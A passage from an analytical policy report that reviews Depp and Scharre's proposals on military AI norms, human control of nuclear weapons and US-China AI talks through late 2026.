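Other governments continued the summits that had begun in The Hague. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States and China sent much smaller delegations than in 2024 and that neither endorsed the final document. Ariga counted 35 endorsers among the 85 states attending, down from about 60 at each of the earlier summits. A few more signed afterwards, and later that month RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, put the total at 40.

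The American absence also affected other countries' decisions. Delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about transatlantic relations had made some governments hesitant to sign (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Dawn, 2026). Horowitz and Kahn suggested that middle powers could carry on without Washington, and that the summits could take over the training and expert help that the declaration's members had begun. Kenya has since offered to host the next summit in April 2027.

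In June 2026 the UN held its first meeting on military AI as a whole, a three-day informal exchange in Geneva. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend and that Russia firmly opposed any binding measures. Proposals ranged from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary information exchanges, but participants agreed only that more talks would be useful. Most states wanted a permanent UN process, according to Just Security. China supported one, although its military interests may make it cautious about binding limits.

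### Whether the norms moved faster

The separate UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, under a convention with 128 member states that decide by consensus. Depp was right that they were slow. AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that states settled on a text defining such weapons only that September. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that governments had significantly watered down the final report. The Political Declaration, by contrast, went from one endorser to 54 in thirteen months.

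On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to develop new rules within two years, without deciding whether they would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026).

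Depp's claim about speed holds for collecting endorsements, but governments give up little by endorsing, and one election halted the work that followed. The treaty talks have continued through three changes of US president because no single government runs them. However, they operate by consensus, so any member can weaken or block the result.

His claim that norms can prepare for a treaty has less support. There is no sign that the declaration shaped the September text. The United States offered a possible model for treaty rules in May 2023, when it and six other states submitted draft articles to the Geneva talks. But those articles covered prohibited weapons, which the declaration left out, and the talks did not adopt them. Leading the declaration also did not bring the United States closer to accepting binding rules.

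Depp's claim that a framework of norms does not preclude a treaty is better supported. Austria endorsed the declaration and agreed to help chair its working groups, while also sponsoring UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. If the Geneva talks fail, supporters of a treaty could take the issue to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text over American and Russian objections, though neither country would have to join the treaty.

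## Human control of nuclear weapons and talks with China

The clause dropped from the Political Declaration in November 2023 concerned nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems through which a government monitors, orders and launches nuclear weapons. Two months later, Depp and Scharre argued in War on the Rocks for human control. They thought AI could strengthen deterrence by detecting an attack earlier and helping a country keep enough weapons to retaliate, so they did not want to keep it out of nuclear operations altogether. But they feared "creeping automation", in which states hand over one task after another without any agreed limit.

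### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Their main example of the danger is a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought this was suspiciously few for an American attack, and the warning radars had not detected any missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction. Depp and Scharre argued that automated systems often lack Petrov's understanding of context, so they could pass a false alarm up the chain of command.

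Software that compared the warning with the radar data might also have caught the 1983 mistake. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, described a harder case from 1979, when someone accidentally loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer (Lin (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). A realistic tape contains all the sensor data a real attack would produce, so Lin thought an AI system that combined those data would almost certainly have reported an attack. To recognize the error, someone would have had to look beyond the sensor data.

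Russia reportedly has a system, Perimeter, that automates much more than the warning. The Soviet Union built it in the 1980s in case an American strike killed its leaders. When the system is active, sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack. If they find any, Perimeter waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders, and if none comes, it passes the authority to launch to a fairly junior officer. In theory, this lets leaders take their time in a crisis because they know retaliation is certain, but it also makes it easier for a nuclear war to start by accident. Perimeter still leaves the last step to a person, so a promise just to keep a human in the loop would not clearly forbid it.

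In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Depp and Scharre called this a landmark but did not think having a person in the loop guaranteed much. Early in the Iraq war, in 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft. People were in the loop both times, but they did not fully understand the automated system they were supposed to control.

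This happens partly because of automation bias and partly because people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in when it fails. Depp and Scharre concluded that militaries have to design the software, the training and the procedures around human psychology. The wording on a screen also matters. If an AI system detects a missile being fuelled and displays "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" states a conclusion that the wider situation may not support.

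Critics of human-control pledges have since concentrated on this kind of decision support. Lin imagined a fully automated chain from sensor data to a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader still decides, which satisfies the pledge, but has no other information to judge by. Depp and Scharre had already raised this problem, asking whether an officer could hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack or whether someone had to understand the data and form a judgment first. Lin's objection therefore applies to governments' pledges but not to the 2024 article.

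Other critics were concerned about systems outside nuclear command and control. John Shanahan, a US Air Force general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned that AI in ordinary intelligence and planning tools could shape what leaders believe in a crisis without their knowing it (Shanahan (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) that software that suggests actions in a conventional war might recommend a strike on a command post that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack.

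Depp and Scharre addressed only part of this. They expected AI to support the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions and asked when that would be appropriate, but they did not discuss conventional strikes that escalate. A rule about who takes part in nuclear decisions can't prevent the accident Klare and Liang described, because nobody on the attacking side would have made a nuclear decision.

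### What they asked of Washington

Depp and Scharre wanted the Pentagon to say which actions count as "critical". The word might cover only what happens immediately around the president, or it might extend down the chain of command to the analysts who process satellite images. They also asked whether people should see the raw data behind a recommendation or only the conclusion. The United States already confirms a possible missile attack with two independent kinds of sensor, and they suggested it could likewise require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. They left most of their other questions for the Pentagon to answer.

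Depp and Scharre also wanted the United States to explicitly reject "dead hand" systems like Perimeter. US policy already seemed to rule them out, but some American analysts had proposed building one because new missiles leave leaders so little time to respond. Depp and Scharre preferred to strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike. They saw an advantage in putting the human-control rule into law, because a later administration would then need Congress to drop it. Members of both parties had introduced a bill to do this in April 2023. The fiscal year 2025 defence authorisation act now calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

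The last request was an official ban on putting nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. Ballistic missiles are also uncrewed, but launching one is a decision to attack. A commander could send an uncrewed bomber or submarine on patrol merely as a warning, and would then depend on its radio link and software, both of which can fail, to keep control of a nuclear weapon. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact, and in 2011 Iran obtained a secret surveillance drone.

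The new American B-21 bomber will be able to fly some missions without a crew, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The general in charge of American bombers said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard for nuclear missions, but that was his preference and not official policy. This request was the easiest of the three to carry out because the Pentagon could adopt it without first defining "critical".

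### Agreement among the nuclear powers

In March 2024, Depp looked for another forum for the clause dropped from the Political Declaration. He preferred the regular conferences of the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who already discuss nuclear disarmament there. He acknowledged that relations among the five limit how useful these meetings can be, and he expected resistance, especially from Russia.

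If Russia and China refused, Depp wanted to build on a 2022 joint statement in which the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised human control over decisions on nuclear use. The three could seek support for it from the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to put pressure on Russia and China. India, Pakistan and Israel, which had made no statements on the subject, could then each join the three or adopt their own policy. Depp did not mention North Korea.

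One difficulty with the plan to pressure Russia and China is that most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have no nuclear weapons, and some would probably object to the joint statement for the same reason that signatories of the Political Declaration objected to the nuclear clause. The statement also needs updating because, as Shanahan noted, it does not mention AI.

Lin cited Depp's article as one of several proposals for agreements like those on nuclear arms. The more basic problem, Lin argued, was that nobody could verify a limit on AI in nuclear command and control. Satellites can detect a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but not the code on a computer. On-site inspectors would do little better, because a determined government could disguise what its software does. The verification schemes that Depp and his colleagues later recommended to the Paris hosts would help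 little, since they are meant for large data centres, not secret military networks.

Depp doesn't answer this in either of his articles from early 2024. But he was asking for public commitments, not an arms-control treaty with inspections, and Lin himself called the existing commitments "useful and helpful". A government also has its own reasons to avoid launching nuclear weapons by mistake, whether or not its rivals can check that it keeps its commitments. Lin expected more from this kind of self-restraint than from agreements. Most of what Depp and Scharre had asked of Washington was also self-restraint that needed no other country's consent.

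### The plan for a working group

In April 2024, Depp proposed an agenda in The Diplomat for the working group that Biden and Xi had promised the previous November. He thought regular contact would be the hardest thing to achieve. China would want to complain about American export controls, and the United States about the use of AI in human rights abuses. The working group could not resolve either complaint, so he advised both sides to move on from them quickly.

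Depp suggested starting with standards for testing and evaluating AI. These mostly concern civilian products, so officials could speak more freely about them than about weapons. Unless the delegations included enough technical experts, he expected the group to share and adopt existing standards instead of writing new ones. Each side would also need a way to report safety incidents so that the other would believe the reports and act on them.

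Depp's military proposal was a procedure for handling drones that stop communicating while American and Chinese naval ships are nearby. The two navies often meet in the Western Pacific, and he expected more and more autonomous vessels to accompany their ships. He considered human control of nuclear weapons "a more fraught topic" but thought talks about it were still possible. Both governments had already expressed support for such control, China at the United Nations, and he wanted them to tell each other how they would put it into practice.

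The two sides met in Geneva the following month. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting concentrated on military uses of AI, the opposite of the order Depp had proposed. The delegations were also badly matched, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. The channel ended with the change of US administration, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the American side.

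### The 2024 statement

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the Chinese government's wording. Two months earlier, China had rejected the outcome document of the Seoul summit on military AI, mainly because of similar language.

In June 2026, Scharre and Depp described the statement as a step they had argued for. There is no evidence that their article influenced either government. The idea was already circulating, since the article mentioned rumours that Biden and Xi would agree on the subject in November 2023.

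The Lima statement is narrower than American policy, because the Nuclear Posture Review covers actions that inform the president's decision and the statement covers only the decision itself. An automated chain that ends in a recommendation to the president would be compatible with the statement. Shanahan welcomed it as an important beginning but similarly complained that it overshadowed the risk of false confidence in the information leaders receive.

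The guest commentator in AI Frontiers was harsher about such pledges, arguing that they were easy for Biden and Xi to make because no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to delegate, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The commentator wanted diplomats to work instead on weapons such as hypersonic missiles, which can leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide, rather than 15 to 30.

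Depp and Scharre had partly answered this in 2024. Soviet leaders did arrange in advance for sensors and a timer to transfer launch authority to a junior officer, and some American analysts wanted a similar system. The nuclear-armed states must also have seen some drawback to the pledge, since none of them supported Mexico's UN resolution on the subject in 2025. But the commentator has a point about the Lima wording, because a leader gives up very little by making a promise about the final decision. Extending the promise to the information behind that decision would restrict leaders more, because it would limit software that militaries want to use.

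By June 2026, Scharre and Depp saw "modest progress" towards agreement among nuclear-armed states. They wrote that much work remained, as it had after the earlier American commitment. Nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the Pentagon was adding AI to the cybersecurity of its nuclear systems. It had also used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. The lower priority of nuclear uses is less reassuring if Shanahan is right that these other uses can influence nuclear decisions.

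### The talks of 2026

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, but Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks.

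The newsletter aisafetychina collected Chinese experts' ideas for the agenda in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending the nuclear consensus to the United Kingdom, France and Russia, which is very close to Depp's P5 plan. He also wanted more detailed operational rules, and considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanges on methods for evaluating models, but warned that China would not accept standards defined by the United States alone. That could be a problem for Depp's suggestion that the two sides adopt existing standards, since they would have to agree on whose standards to use.

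The first round of the dialogue took place in September, four months after the announcement. China's commerce ministry said it was held during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Xinhua announced another round for November (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

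Nuclear weapons do not seem to have been a priority for that round. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary that drew on conversations with people involved in the talks, Yuyuan Tantian expected the round to cover how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring in other countries. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate session on AI.

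This agenda has much in common with Depp's. His first suggestions included testing methods and incident reports, and three meetings between the presidents in one year have provided the regular contact he thought would be hardest to achieve. Neither government has announced a procedure for drones at sea, though the work on military communications might lead to one. His advice to set grievances aside will be hard to follow while the dialogue is part of the trade consultations. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump also rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

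On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This could be a broader commitment than the one made in Lima. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike would presumably count as a major operation. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Until they do, it is open to the criticism Depp and Scharre made in 2024, because humans were also involved in firing the Patriots in 2003.

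Russia now seems to be the only member of the P5 without a public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November, in the first talks their countries' leaders have held together, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). It is not known whether they discussed AI.
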